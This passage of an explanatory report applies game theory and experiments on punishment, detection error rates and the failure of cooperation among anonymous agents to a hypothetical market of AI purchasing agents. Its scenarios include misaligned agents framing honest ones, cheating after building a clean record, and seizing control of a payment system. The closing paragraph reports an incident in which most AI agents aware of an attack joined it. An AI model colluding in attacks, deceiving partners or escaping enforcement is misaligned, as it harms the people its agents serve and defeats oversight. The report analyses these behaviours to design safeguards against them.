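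Robustness is also harder to achieve when sending a message slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Abraham and colleagues consider such a case, in which a protocol benefits everyone but requires some communication. Suppose agent *i* sends the first message, to agent *j*. If *j* is a faulty agent that never communicates, *i* would have done better not to send it. A robust strategy must be best whatever the faulty agents do, so this one is not robust, even with *k* = *t* = 1 and a million agents. In the only robust equilibrium, nobody sends anything. Cheap-talk models avoid the problem only by assuming that messages don't lower payoffs, whereas every message a language-model agent sends uses computing resources.

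A mediator also cannot make agents report truthfully. If each purchasing agent answers yes or no, the agents may want to know only whether the number of yeses is odd. In that case, an agent that lies gives all the others the wrong answer, but can get the right one itself by reversing the result it receives.

A designer can settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which deviating brings at most a small gain. Abraham and colleagues find this reasonable because writing or installing different software is a nuisance and may be risky. They cite a video-streaming system that limits the gain from deviating to 10 per cent and in return lets members come and go, which several stricter systems do not. Size may also help, since *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that large games have some built-in resistance to faulty players and coalitions. In the shared list of dishonest sellers, for example,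 five idle agents reduce each contributor's payoff by only 0.25. But the bargaining game, however large, still collapses when one player leaves.

### Selfish agents that prepare for the worst

Aiyer and colleagues used the BAR (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) model for their backup service. The model changes what counts as a best response, which gets around the problem that messages take resources to send. Rational agents in the service judge each strategy by its worst possible result, given that up to *t* unknown agents may be Byzantine.

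Suppose a protocol works as long as no more than 33 of 100 agents are silent. Each agent gets a payoff of 10 if the system works, and taking part reduces an agent's payoff by 1. An agent that takes part gets at least 9. If it stays silent and 33 Byzantine agents do the same, the system fails and the agent gets nothing. An agent that wants to avoid this result takes part, although it would get 1 more by staying silent if fewer agents were faulty.

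This makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium when fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine, but it doesn't protect against coalitions of selfish agents. It also depends on how agents regard risk, because an agent that thinks 33 partners are very unlikely to be silent would rather save the effort. Abraham and colleagues add that such systems can be awkward in practice, because some require fixed membership and make members send useless data to keep bandwidth use equal.

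"Altruistic" is a misleading name for the remaining type. These agents follow the protocol because someone asked them to, even when deviating would benefit them, and Abraham and colleagues suggest calling them "obedient". Many people behave this way when they leave file-sharing software on its default settings. Aligned AI agents that follow their instructions would also fit this description, unless their owners instruct them to take every advantage they can.

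### Getting the right outcome despite faulty participants

A group can end up with the wrong result even when following the rules is each agent's best choice. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, illustrates this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each agent does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others do. But if a faulty agent bids more than the item is worth to anyone, the item goes to that agent instead of the one that values it most.

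Eliaz therefore sets two requirements. Each non-faulty agent's strategy must remain best whoever the faulty agents are and whatever they do, and the outcome must remain one that the designer wants. In Eliaz's mechanism, every agent tells an organiser what all the agents' preferences are, which outcome the designer's rule would choose for them, and a whole number. With a hundred agents and up to five faulty ones, the organiser proceeds as follows:

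1. If at least 95 agents agree on the preferences and the outcome, the organiser adopts that outcome.
2. If exactly 94 agree, the other six can replace the outcome. All six must name the same alternative, and none of them may prefer it according to the preferences that the 94 reported.
3. In all other cases, the agent that named the highest number chooses the outcome.

At least one of the six dissenters must be non-faulty. That agent has nothing to gain by overturning the choice of the other 94 if they have told the truth, but it may gain if they have coordinated on a lie. The last rule makes disorder unstable, because an agent that dislikes the result could get its way by naming a higher number.

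The mechanism works with *n* ≥ 3 agents if fewer than *n*/2 − 1 are faulty, which allows 48 out of 100. The faulty share can exceed a third because a trusted organiser receives all the reports, so nobody can tell different agents different things.

The designer's rule must also meet two conditions. First, it must choose any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank at the top. Second, if it drops an outcome after preferences change, there must be some alternative that more than *t* agents previously liked no better than that outcome, and that at least one of those agents now prefers to it. The agents must also know one another's preferences, which is a harder requirement for a market because purchasing agents with secret budgets lack that knowledge.

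### When fear of malicious agents helps

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures how much malicious players harm a group of selfish players. Its "price of malice" is the ratio of the selfish players' cost at the worst equilibrium with malicious players to their cost at the worst equilibrium without them. A price above 1 means that the malicious players make the selfish players worse off.

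They applied it to a game about computer viruses. Suppose 10,000 computers form a square grid. Each owner can install protection for 1 or risk an infection that costs 100. A virus starts at a random computer and infects every unprotected computer connected to it. In an unprotected cluster of *s* computers, each has an *s*/10,000 chance of infection, so its expected loss is *s*/100. Owners therefore buy protection only when their cluster would otherwise exceed about 100 computers.

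Such clusters are too large for the common good. A square cluster of 100 computers has a total expected loss of 100. Protecting one column of ten would split it into clusters of 50 and 40, with losses of 25 and 16. Adding 10 for the protection brings the new total to 51. But one owner cannot split the cluster alone and has no reason to be the first to add protection.

A malicious player falsely claims to be protected. If it sits between two clusters of 100, it joins them into one of 201 and doubles everyone's expected loss. According to *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (Schmid, 2007), when the selfish players do not know that malicious players exist, the price of malice is never below 1 and grows faster than the number of malicious players.

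The result can reverse when the selfish players know how many players are malicious and expect them in the worst possible places. More owners then install protection, and the benefit may outweigh the damage. Schmid calls this the "fear factor" and shows that in this game it cannot exceed a fixed constant, however many malicious players there are. *Fear in Mediation*, by Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues, describes the improvement as slight.

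It also relies on exaggerated fear. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, object to the assumption that each selfish player behaves as though all the malicious ones were attacking it personally. They found that malice can help even without this assumption. In a version of one of their examples, two purchasing agents face the sharing dilemma from the start of this report, in which both withhold and get 0. A third agent can inspect them, which lowers its own payoff, and impose a loss of 2 on any agent that withholds. A selfish third agent would not inspect, but one that wants to hurt the others would, so they share to avoid the loss and get 3 each.

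This result depends on the hostile agent being short-sighted, which Babaioff and colleagues call "myopic" malice. A hostile agent that looked further ahead would not inspect, and the other two would go back to withholding. The finding therefore supports having inspectors but gives little reason to tolerate hostile agents.

Díaz and colleagues showed that a mediator can produce the fear without any malicious players. In the virus game, their mediator usually recommends an almost ideal pattern of protection, but occasionally recommends a dangerous one in which all the unprotected computers form a single cluster. An owner told to install protection cannot tell which pattern is in use, so it complies. Total costs come within a constant factor of the minimum, but the method allows occasional mass infections by design, which would be unacceptable if a single outbreak could be catastrophic. The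 method also does not extend to a broad class of congestion games, including those in which Babaioff and colleagues found that malice helps, because no mediator in these games improves on the best Nash equilibrium.

### What a market designer would have to know

To apply (*k*, *t*)-robustness to the hundred purchasing agents, a designer would have to estimate how many could act together. Counting owners would not be enough, because agents with different owners that run on the same model might act as a coalition without agreeing to. Forty such agents would exceed the coalition of 28 that a protocol relying on talk alone can withstand.

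To set punishments and rewards, the designer must know the agents' payoffs, including payments from outside the market, like those Qubic made in its campaign against Monero. A supplier might pay an agent's owner more than any deposit the market could take away. The designer needs an upper bound on such payments rather than an average, because one unusually good offer to one agent can be enough to break the protocol.

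The BAR model and the fear factor depend instead on what agents believe and how they respond to risk. A designer could test this in language-model agents by varying the stated number of faulty partners and the cost of taking part, and recording when the agents stop cooperating. Fear may not help, since a warning about Byzantine partners made agreement rarer in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues.

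## What a few unconditional defectors do to cooperation

A selfish agent's best choice depends on the kinds of partner it might meet, and even a very unlikely kind can change that choice. In the sharing game described earlier, each agent gets 3 if both share and 0 if both withhold. If only one shares, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. Patient agents can keep sharing if the game has no fixed end.

Suppose instead that both agents know the game ends after 1,000 rounds. Nothing follows the last round, so both withhold in it. Their choices in round 999 then cannot affect round 1,000, so they withhold in round 999 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

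### How a rare type of partner can sustain cooperation

A little doubt can reverse this result, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). Suppose agent B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that agent A plays tit-for-tat, which means that A shares in the first round and then copies whatever B did in the round before. Otherwise A is selfish, as B certainly is. The argument has four steps:

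1. If A withholds after B has shared, B knows that A is selfish. Both then withhold until the end, so A gains at most 4 by withholding.
2. B can share until A withholds. With 100 rounds left, this brings B 300 if A plays tit-for-tat and loses B at most 1 if A does not. B can therefore expect at least 0.05 × 300 − 1 = 14.
3. A selfish A that imitates tit-for-tat ends up within 5 of B's total, so A also has a lot to gain from keeping B in doubt.
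4. If *q* is the chance that A plays tit-for-tat, a selfish A imitates it with certainty while more than 4/*q* + 2 rounds remain. For *q* = 5 per cent, that is 82 rounds.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agents share for at least the first 917, excluding equilibria that are worse for both agents than another equilibrium. The number of rounds in which either agent withholds has a fixed upper limit, however long the game. Kreps and colleagues consider their limits loose, and in one example they expect defection only in the last round.

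Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is selfish, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A keeps cooperating in the hope that B will think it unselfish, and B cooperates because it benefits too. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in an experiment in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

However, tit-for-tat is only one of many rare types that agents might expect. Under the "folk theorem" of game theory, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that a long but finite game can produce the same range of outcomes. The outcome depends on which kind of irrational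 player the others think they might face, even if they think such a player is very unlikely.

For example, A might share in every round and B in only two rounds out of three, which gives A an average of 1.67 and B an average of 3.33. Selfish agents might keep to this uneven pattern if each feared that the other would follow it until someone broke it, and then withhold forever. But a rare type that always withholds doesn't sustain any sharing in this game, because it behaves just as a selfish agent would in the last round, so the backward reasoning still applies.

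### How a rare bad type can ruin honest agents

The fear of a bad type can also make honest agents behave badly. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which an expert's concern for its reputation destroys all the gains from trade. In Wolitzky's version, from *Reputation in Markets* (2024), the expert is a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether they were necessary.

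Suppose customers stop hiring a mechanic who has replaced 100 engines in a row. A good mechanic who has replaced 99 will do a tune-up next, even if the car needs an engine, to prove he isn't one of the bad mechanics, who always replace engines. Customers foresee this, so they stop hiring after 99. The same reasoning applies after 98, and so on down to zero, so nobody hires the mechanic at all, even if bad mechanics are extremely rare.

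If the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2, this happens whenever the mechanic's discount factor is above 0.75, assuming customers would always hire a mechanic who had proved to be good. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but a good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

An auditing agent that inspects sellers for the hundred purchasing agents could fall into the same trap. If misaligned auditors report every seller as a fraud, an aligned auditor that has met several frauds in a row has a reason to clear the next one, to avoid looking misaligned. The trap arises only if clients never learn whether a report was right.

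The collapse also depends on clients caring only about the current transaction. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable if all parties have long-run objectives. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identify two further conditions in *When is Reputation Bad?*: clients are free to stay away, and every action that would attract them might also be a sign of a bad type. Adding a few experts who are certain to do the right thing helps little. With the payoffs above, clients always hire if the chance that an expert is this reliable type exceeds one third. When the reliable and bad types are both rare, the reliable type must be far more common than the bad one to prevent the collapse.

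### Cooperation enforced by contagion

Most purchasing agents deal with many partners. Suppose the hundred agents meet in random pairs each round and play the sharing game without learning who their partners are. A cheated agent cannot identify the culprit later to punish it. The economists Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that such a group can still cooperate through contagion, in which each agent shares until a partner withholds, then withholds from everyone.

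A single act of withholding turns its victim into a defector, those two turn two more, and within about ten rounds nobody shares. An agent that cares enough about later rounds therefore has a reason not to withhold in the first place. The spread takes only slightly longer in a larger population, so contagion can deter agents that are only moderately patient.

One permanent defector is enough to end cooperation under this arrangement, because it starts the collapse in the first round. With five among the hundred purchasing agents, the other 95 would stop sharing within about seven rounds. Kandori and Ellison both saw this weakness, as Sugaya and Wolitzky recount in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020). Kandori noted that contagion punishes innocent players and that a little noise destroys cooperation. Ellison found a version that withstands occasional random mistakes, but acknowledged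 that it would not withstand a player who always defects.

Smaller groups are more likely to avoid permanent defectors. If each agent independently has a 5 per cent chance of being one, a group of 100 has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing none. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that if the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size under contagion is about 1 divided by the chance that an agent is a defector, or 20 agents here. Even a group of 20 has only a 36 per cent chance of containing no defectors. If the hundred purchasing agents split at random into five groups of 20, on average 1.6 groups would contain none of the five misaligned agents.

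### Why large anonymous groups cannot cooperate

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that in a large anonymous population no rule, even one more forgiving than contagion, can sustain cooperation among selfish agents, however patient they are. Their result, which they call an anti-folk theorem, assumes that some agents may be commitment types that always defect, and that the distribution of their number is "smooth", meaning roughly that *n* defectors are about as likely as *n* + 1, for every *n*.

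To see why smoothness matters, suppose a selfish agent starts to withhold in every round. The population then behaves as if it contained one more permanent defector. The other agents already thought that number of defectors about as likely as the true one, so they cannot treat the extra withholding as evidence of cheating, and total sharing hardly changes. The imitator therefore does almost as well as a real defector. Real defectors do better than agents that share, because they receive the same help and give none. All selfish agents would prefer to imitate them unless there were almost no sharing to exploit, so there is almost no sharing in equilibrium.

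The strength of this effect depends on Δ, which measures how much the probabilities change when the number of defectors rises by one. If each agent is a defector with the same independent probability, Δ is simply the probability of the likeliest number of defectors among an agent's potential partners. By a formula in Sugaya and Wolitzky's working paper, selfish agents in the sharing game can average at most 12Δ. With a 5 per cent chance of defection, the limits are:

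| Agents | Δ | Highest possible average payoff (3 if everyone shares) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 0.022 |

The theorem therefore allows considerable cooperation among a hundred agents but almost none among thousands. It does not guarantee that the hundred agents can reach the limit.

Cooperation breaks down because agents don't know how many defectors there are, rather than because of the number itself. If everyone knew that exactly five of the hundred agents were defectors, though not which five, the group would eventually notice if a sixth agent defected too, and could respond by ending cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that sufficiently patient agents could keep sharing in this case, for an average payoff of about 2.8. The theorem also fails if everyone knows that the number of defectors is even, since one imitator would make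 it odd, but Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case artificial.

The theorem concerns agents that would defect if they gained by it. It also allows for other fixed types, including agents that share whatever happens. If most of the purchasing agents are aligned in the sense that they always share, five defectors impose a direct loss on them but do not make cooperation unravel. The danger of unraveling is greater if owners instruct their agents to pursue every advantage.

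### What changes when agents know one another and talk

If agents recognise their partners, each pair can treat its dealings as a separate game. An agent stops sharing with a partner that has cheated it and keeps sharing with the rest, so a few defectors do little harm. But in a population of 100, any two agents meet only once in 99 rounds on average, so the threat of losing one partner is weak unless agents are very patient.

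Other agents could punish the offender too, but they first have to find out who it is. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, proved that actions alone spread this information too slowly. An agent learns only whether its partner shared, so it gets one bit per meeting. Keeping track of *N* agents takes on the order of *N* bits, and so on the order of *N* rounds. Moderately patient agents don't care about a punishment that far away.

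The proof treats each agent's type as a vote on what another agent observes. If *N* agents vote on one yes-or-no outcome, their average influence is greatest under majority rule, where a single vote decides the result with probability only about 1/√*N*. With *k* such outcomes, the average influence is at most about √(*k*/*N*), so it is negligible unless *k* is comparable to *N*.

Ordinary conversation solves this problem because one message can describe many agents. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, every agent keeps a blacklist of agents it believes did not share with a non-defector. Before each round, partners exchange blacklists and update their own. Each then shares with its partner unless that partner is on its list. News of an offence reaches everyone in about 10 rounds in a population of 100, and about 17 in a population of 10,000.

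The table below gives rough calculations of the smallest discount factor at which an agent in the sharing game does better by sharing than by withholding.

| What agents respond to | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Their own past dealings with the partner | 0.97 | 0.9997 |
| Blacklists exchanged at every meeting | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Blacklists form only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose an agent's list is so long that it believes only one other agent is not a defector. The two will rarely meet, so it has no reason to share even with that agent. The possibility of such cases can make cooperation unravel even when nobody thinks they are likely. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this problem with a more complicated scheme, in which agents cooperate only after learning that enough of the population are not defectors. Agents also label each report with the chain of agents that passed it on, so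 that others can rely on reports that did not pass through the accused.

Neither scheme deals with malicious accusations, which Sugaya and Wolitzky leave as an open question. Five misaligned purchasing agents could get honest agents blacklisted, and the false reports would spread as fast as true ones. If agents waited for six different accusers before believing a charge, five liars could not frame an honest agent, but a real cheat could exploit five partners before anyone else reacted.

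Selfish agents may also have reasons to lie. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that if both sides of a trade can gain by cheating, agents will report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. This limit disappears if only one side can gain. They recommend arranging trades so that one side moves first or an outside authority guarantees that side's performance.

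### Why rewards fail where fines can work

Knowing who defected helps only if the group can make that agent worse off than those who cooperate. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that this is often impossible for public goods, even when everyone can see who contributed.

For example, if five of the 100 agents do not contribute to the shared list of dishonest sellers, those five gain 4.75 each and the other 95 gain 3.75 each. If the contributors pay one another bonuses as encouragement, their average gain stays at 3.75, or slightly less after transaction fees, because the money only moves between them. An agent that neither contributes nor pays bonuses still gains 4.75.

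Sugaya and Wolitzky call such behaviour "population dominant", meaning it always earns more than the population's average payoff, by an amount that grows with the share of agents doing something else. Contributors could threaten to abandon the list if one more agent stopped working. But when the number of permanent defectors is uncertain, they cannot make the list's survival depend closely on that number without often abandoning the list anyway. In a large population, selfish agents therefore almost never contribute in equilibrium.

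A fine can work because it takes money from an agent without its consent. With a fine of 1.5, each non-contributor gets 3.25, less than the 3.75 each contributor gets. The five misaligned agents still do not contribute, but the others no longer have a reason to copy them.

Many tasks fall between a private favour and a public good. Suppose helping a partner lowers the helper's payoff by *C*, raises the partner's by *B*, and raises everyone else's by *X*. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that large populations with permanent defectors cannot sustain help if

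*X* > (*B* − *C*)/2.

If *X* is below this threshold, sufficiently patient agents that can see all past actions can sustain cooperation by refusing to help defectors. In the sharing game, *B* is 4 and *C* is 1, so the threshold is 1.5. Above the threshold, a defector that nobody helps still does better than average because it benefits so much from the help others give each other. Help that benefits more bystanders is more valuable, but it is also harder to sustain by denying defectors direct help.

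Rewards can sustain cooperation if they come from outside the group. In a variant of the model, employers pay agents that contribute. If each employer might be a type that never pays, then in a large population almost no employers pay and almost no agents contribute. But if everyone knows that the employers are rational, or a single rational employer has enough money, there can be an equilibrium in which all the selfish agents contribute. The operator of a purchasing market could act as the employer if the agents trusted it to pay.

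### Which conditions decide the outcome in a market

Blacklists and fines work only if someone can recognise the offender. An agent that can take a new name after every offence is effectively anonymous, however good the group's records are. But names can be useful even if nobody can verify them. Deb (2020), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, showed that sufficiently patient players in an otherwise anonymous market can cooperate if they announce a name before each transaction.

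Group size and patience matter less when records are better. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that if every agent learns its current partner's standing before dealing with it, cooperation is possible even in an infinite population. A reliable public register could give purchasing agents this information. Without a register or blacklists, the group has to be small or its members very patient. If an owner starts an agent for one purchase and then deletes it, the agent has no future of its own to protect, so the record would have to follow the owner.

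The right penalty depends on the task. When purchasing agents exchange checks in pairs, refusing to deal with a cheat is enough. For the shared list, the group needs either a fine or a way to cut off an agent's access so that it gains nothing from the list. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that a one-time punishment by a specialised enforcer sustains cooperation best if enforcers are effective enough, though someone has to give the enforcer a reason to act.

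## The costs and error rates of detecting and punishing deviants

Even an enforcer with a good reason to act has to spot possible deviants, decide which of them are guilty, and impose a penalty that matters to the guilty ones. Someone also has to supply the resources for this work.

### Why most suspects can be innocent

Suppose ten of 1,000 agents are misaligned, and a test catches 95 per cent of misaligned agents but wrongly flags 5 per cent of aligned ones. On average, it flags 9.5 misaligned agents and 49.5 aligned ones, so only about one in six flagged agents is misaligned.

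The share of flagged agents that are misaligned depends heavily on how common misaligned agents are. Among the hundred purchasing agents, five of which are misaligned, the same test flags an average of 4.75 misaligned agents and 4.75 aligned ones, so half of those flagged are misaligned. If only one agent in 10,000 were misaligned, about one flagged agent in 500 would be misaligned.

Repeating the test helps a great deal if its errors are independent. For the 1,000 agents, the averages are:

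| Rule for flagging an agent | Misaligned agents flagged | Aligned agents flagged | Share of suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, positive | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two tests, both positive | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Three tests, at least two positive | 9.9 | 7.2 | 58% |
| Three tests, all positive | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

In practice, the errors may have lasting causes. An aligned agent that places orders at odd hours for a good reason will look suspicious every time. If half of the false alarms are of this kind, about 25 aligned agents will fail however often the enforcer repeats the test. A different check, such as whether the goods arrived, would then be more useful than repeating the test.

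Whether to act on a single positive result depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Since the 59 flagged agents include 5.2 aligned agents for every misaligned one, excluding them all is worthwhile only if leaving a misaligned agent in place does more than 5.2 times as much harm as excluding an aligned one. That may be true of agents that hold payment credentials, but probably not of agents that only post reviews.

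### Deviants with a clean record

Many tests rely on an agent's past behaviour. They work well against an agent that cheats at random. If it cheats in 2 per cent of its deals, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of completing 200 deals honestly. But an agent that plans to cheat only once, when a deal is worth a thousand times the usual amount, has a perfect record until then. More tests of that record don't help, because they are all based on the same honest deals.

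A market can limit the damage by raising each agent's spending limit slowly. For selfish agents, the limit should keep the gain from cheating below the value of the future trade they would lose. In the sharing game, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects 3 in every later round values that future trade at 27, so it would cheat for any larger immediate gain. A hostile agent may not value future trade at all, so its limit has to depend on how much damage the market can tolerate. The enforcer could also stage high-stakes deals as tests, but these would work only if agents could not tell them from real deals.

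### When a penalty deters

A selfish agent that does not mind risk will keep to a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

This assumes that the enforcer never punishes the innocent. If it sometimes does, an agent may have to pay even if it behaves well, so what deters it is the difference between the two chances. With *p* as the chance of a penalty for deviants, *q* as the chance for everyone else, *F* as the penalty and *g* as the gain, the condition becomes

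(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*.

An agent that stops contributing to the shared list of dishonest sellers gains 0.95, because it saves 1 unit of effort and loses 0.05 in benefits. With the test described above, a fine of 1.06 is enough to deter it. If the test catches only 10 per cent of deviants and still flags 5 per cent of the agents that contribute, the fine has to exceed 19. If the test flags contributors and non-contributors equally often, no fine will deter agents from stopping.

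Larger fines can make up for poor detection only as long as agents can pay them. If an agent has a deposit of 5 and nothing else to lose, *p* has to exceed *q* by at least 19 percentage points, however large the official fine.

Neither a penalty nor the loss of future trade deters broken agents or commitment types. A penalty also does not deter an agent that expects to gain enough power that nobody can punish it afterwards, for example by seizing control of the payment system. Detecting such agents is still useful if it happens early enough for the enforcer to exclude or restrict them.

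### Who pays for punishment

Suppose the 95 contributors to the shared list fine each of the five misaligned agents, and each fine takes 0.1 from every agent that helps impose it. A contributor that helps impose all five fines gains 3.25 instead of 3.75. A contributor that leaves the punishment to others still gains 3.75, and is called a second-order free rider because it does its share of the work but not of the enforcement.

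Sigmund, in *Punish or perish?*, explains how such agents can undermine punishment in a population where successful strategies spread:

1. While most agents punish, defectors do badly and cannot spread.
2. Agents that contribute without punishing do as well as punishers when there are no defectors, and better whenever a few appear. They slowly become more common.
3. Eventually there are too few punishers to restrain the defectors, which take over.
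4. Punishers cannot easily return, because a few punishers among many defectors pay heavily for punishing while hardly affecting any one defector.

One way to get agents to punish deviants is to punish those that don't. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed "moralistic" strategies, in which agents follow a rule and punish anyone who breaks it or fails to punish. If the penalties are large enough and everyone else follows the strategy, no agent gains by breaking the rule or failing to punish.

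This reasoning does not require the rule to be useful, as the paper's title indicates. It applies equally to a rule that every purchasing agent must pay 1 a day to a worthless rating service. If the five misaligned agents managed to establish such a rule, the other 95 might keep enforcing it against one another.

Sigmund doubts that this kind of punishment is stable. When almost everyone obeys, agents that would not punish a non-punisher are rarely penalized, so they can become more common by chance. Experiments had also failed to show that people punish non-punishers. Sigmund also describes a case where agents can stay out of the joint project. If defectors take over, the project becomes unattractive and most agents leave. Cooperation and punishment can then start again among the few that remain.

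Agents could also punish deviants together. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which group members punish cheaters only if enough others are willing to join in, so nobody has to confront many defectors alone.

A market might instead pay a specialist from a common fund. But if the specialist keeps the fines, it profits from false alarms. With the single test above, 49.5 of its 59 fines would come from aligned agents, so it would have little reason to look for a better test. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports a related problem in a 12-round game with 668 people, in which some players decided how much money to share and others could take money from them as punishment. Paying the punishers a bonus for punishing made cooperation less stable, even after players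 had seen how the punishers behaved. People may not see a fine as a sign of disapproval if the punisher profits from it.

### What people do when they can fine one another

If people cared only about money, they would never pay to punish someone they would not meet again. Sigmund describes experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that tested this. In their 2002 study, people played six rounds of a public goods game without fines and six with them. The groups changed after every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Without fines, contributions began at slightly more than half of what players had and then declined. With fines, they began at close to 60 per cent and, according to Sigmund, quickly rose to almost 100 per cent.

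Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism*, explain how a few selfish members can undermine cooperation when nobody can impose fines. Many people contribute if they expect others to, but slightly less than they expect others to give. If they expect 80 per cent, they might give 50. After seeing that, they expect 50 and give 30, and so on. In theory, a small selfish minority can make zero cooperation the only equilibrium, even if most people would gladly return others' cooperation. If members can punish individuals directly, a minority willing to do so can discipline a selfish majority.

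These results do not hold everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a project that paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token invested. When fines were available, a player could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another. Nobody learned who had fined them.

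The students fined high contributors as well as low ones. In some cities, they punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, just as harshly as they punished free riders. The more a city's students did this, the less they contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). Six of the cities show the range:

| City | Average contribution without fines (of 20) | Average contribution with fines |
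|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. One possible reason follows from the deterrence condition: if contributors are about as likely to be fined as free riders, *p* − *q* is close to zero, and contributing does little to reduce the chance of a fine. Herrmann and colleagues found that high contributors were punished more harshly in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The study had only one group of students from each city, so these correlations cannot show what caused the differences between cities.

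Punishment also uses up much of the gain from the cooperation it produces. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each token contributed raised the group's total earnings by 0.6, while each token spent on punishment lowered them by 4. Each token spent on punishment therefore had to bring in nearly seven extra tokens of contributions to offset that loss. Average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines than in those without, although punishment should become rarer once most people cooperate.

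How much punishing costs the punisher also matters. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed ten-person groups through successive generations of participants. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent. At 2 cents they fell and then recovered, but at 5 cents they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations.

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would also enforce a wasteful rule. Every unit invested returned only 0.8 units to the group, so the best outcome was for nobody to invest. Players who could punish each other invested an average of 3.4 units a round, compared with 0.7 for those who could not, and ended the experiment with 10.8 fewer units each. When Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions to other people, more than half rated investing nothing as very inappropriate.

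However, people may not enforce just any rule. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) found that people punished cooperators more when the majority cooperated than when it defected, the opposite of what would happen if they punished whatever was unusual. The wasteful investments in the study by Abbink and colleagues may have attracted support because they looked like generosity.

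### Starting with small penalties

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied irrigation systems, pastures and other shared resources that their users had managed for generations. Where these arrangements lasted, a first offence typically brought only a small penalty, and penalties increased for repeated or more serious offences. Monitors were often users themselves or answered to the users.

These graduated sanctions suit an enforcer with an imperfect test. Suppose a first positive result brings a warning, a second brings a fine and a third leads to exclusion. If errors are independent and occur at the rates used above, three tests would exclude one in 8,000 aligned agents and 86 per cent of misaligned ones. The warning and fine also give the owner of a broken agent time to repair it.

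A hostile agent gets two more chances to offend after the enforcer first catches it, which is too many if a single offence can be disastrous. An agent that can change its name after every offence may never receive more than a warning.

### How much depends on human emotions

People's willingness to punish seems to come largely from anger. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) cites experiments in which making people angry led them to punish more. Anger might explain why second-order free riding is less of a problem among people than theory predicts. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) found that people inclined to free-ride on others' contributions were still willing to punish. *Punishment* (2019), a review, cites a one-round game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators.

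It is less clear whether people punish offences against strangers. In one of the experiments that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, 55 per cent of bystanders gave up money to punish a player who had shared less than half of a sum of money with someone else. But *Do humans really punish altruistically?* found that victims punished unfair treatment while witnesses did not, and that the witnesses felt envy rather than moral anger. Most agents in a large market would be witnesses to any given offence.

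Agents without anger would need some other reason to punish. Their owners could instruct them to punish, but each owner would save money by leaving it to other people's agents. A lack of emotion might also help, since Herrmann and colleagues think revenge probably motivates much of the punishment of high contributors. A misaligned agent could still fine aligned ones as a calculated way to drive out inspectors. Agents also might not respond to a fine as people do, because part of its effect on people may come from shame. The base-rate calculation and the deterrence condition don't depend on emotions, but the large gains in the human experiments might, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gains among language-model agents.

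## What AI agents do when other agents break the rules

Fines, blacklists and vetoes all depend on agents that act when they see another agent break a rule. An agent that sees a violation can object, report the offender, punish it, do nothing or join in. The largest body of evidence on what current AI agents do comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which most of the agents that knew about an attack joined it.

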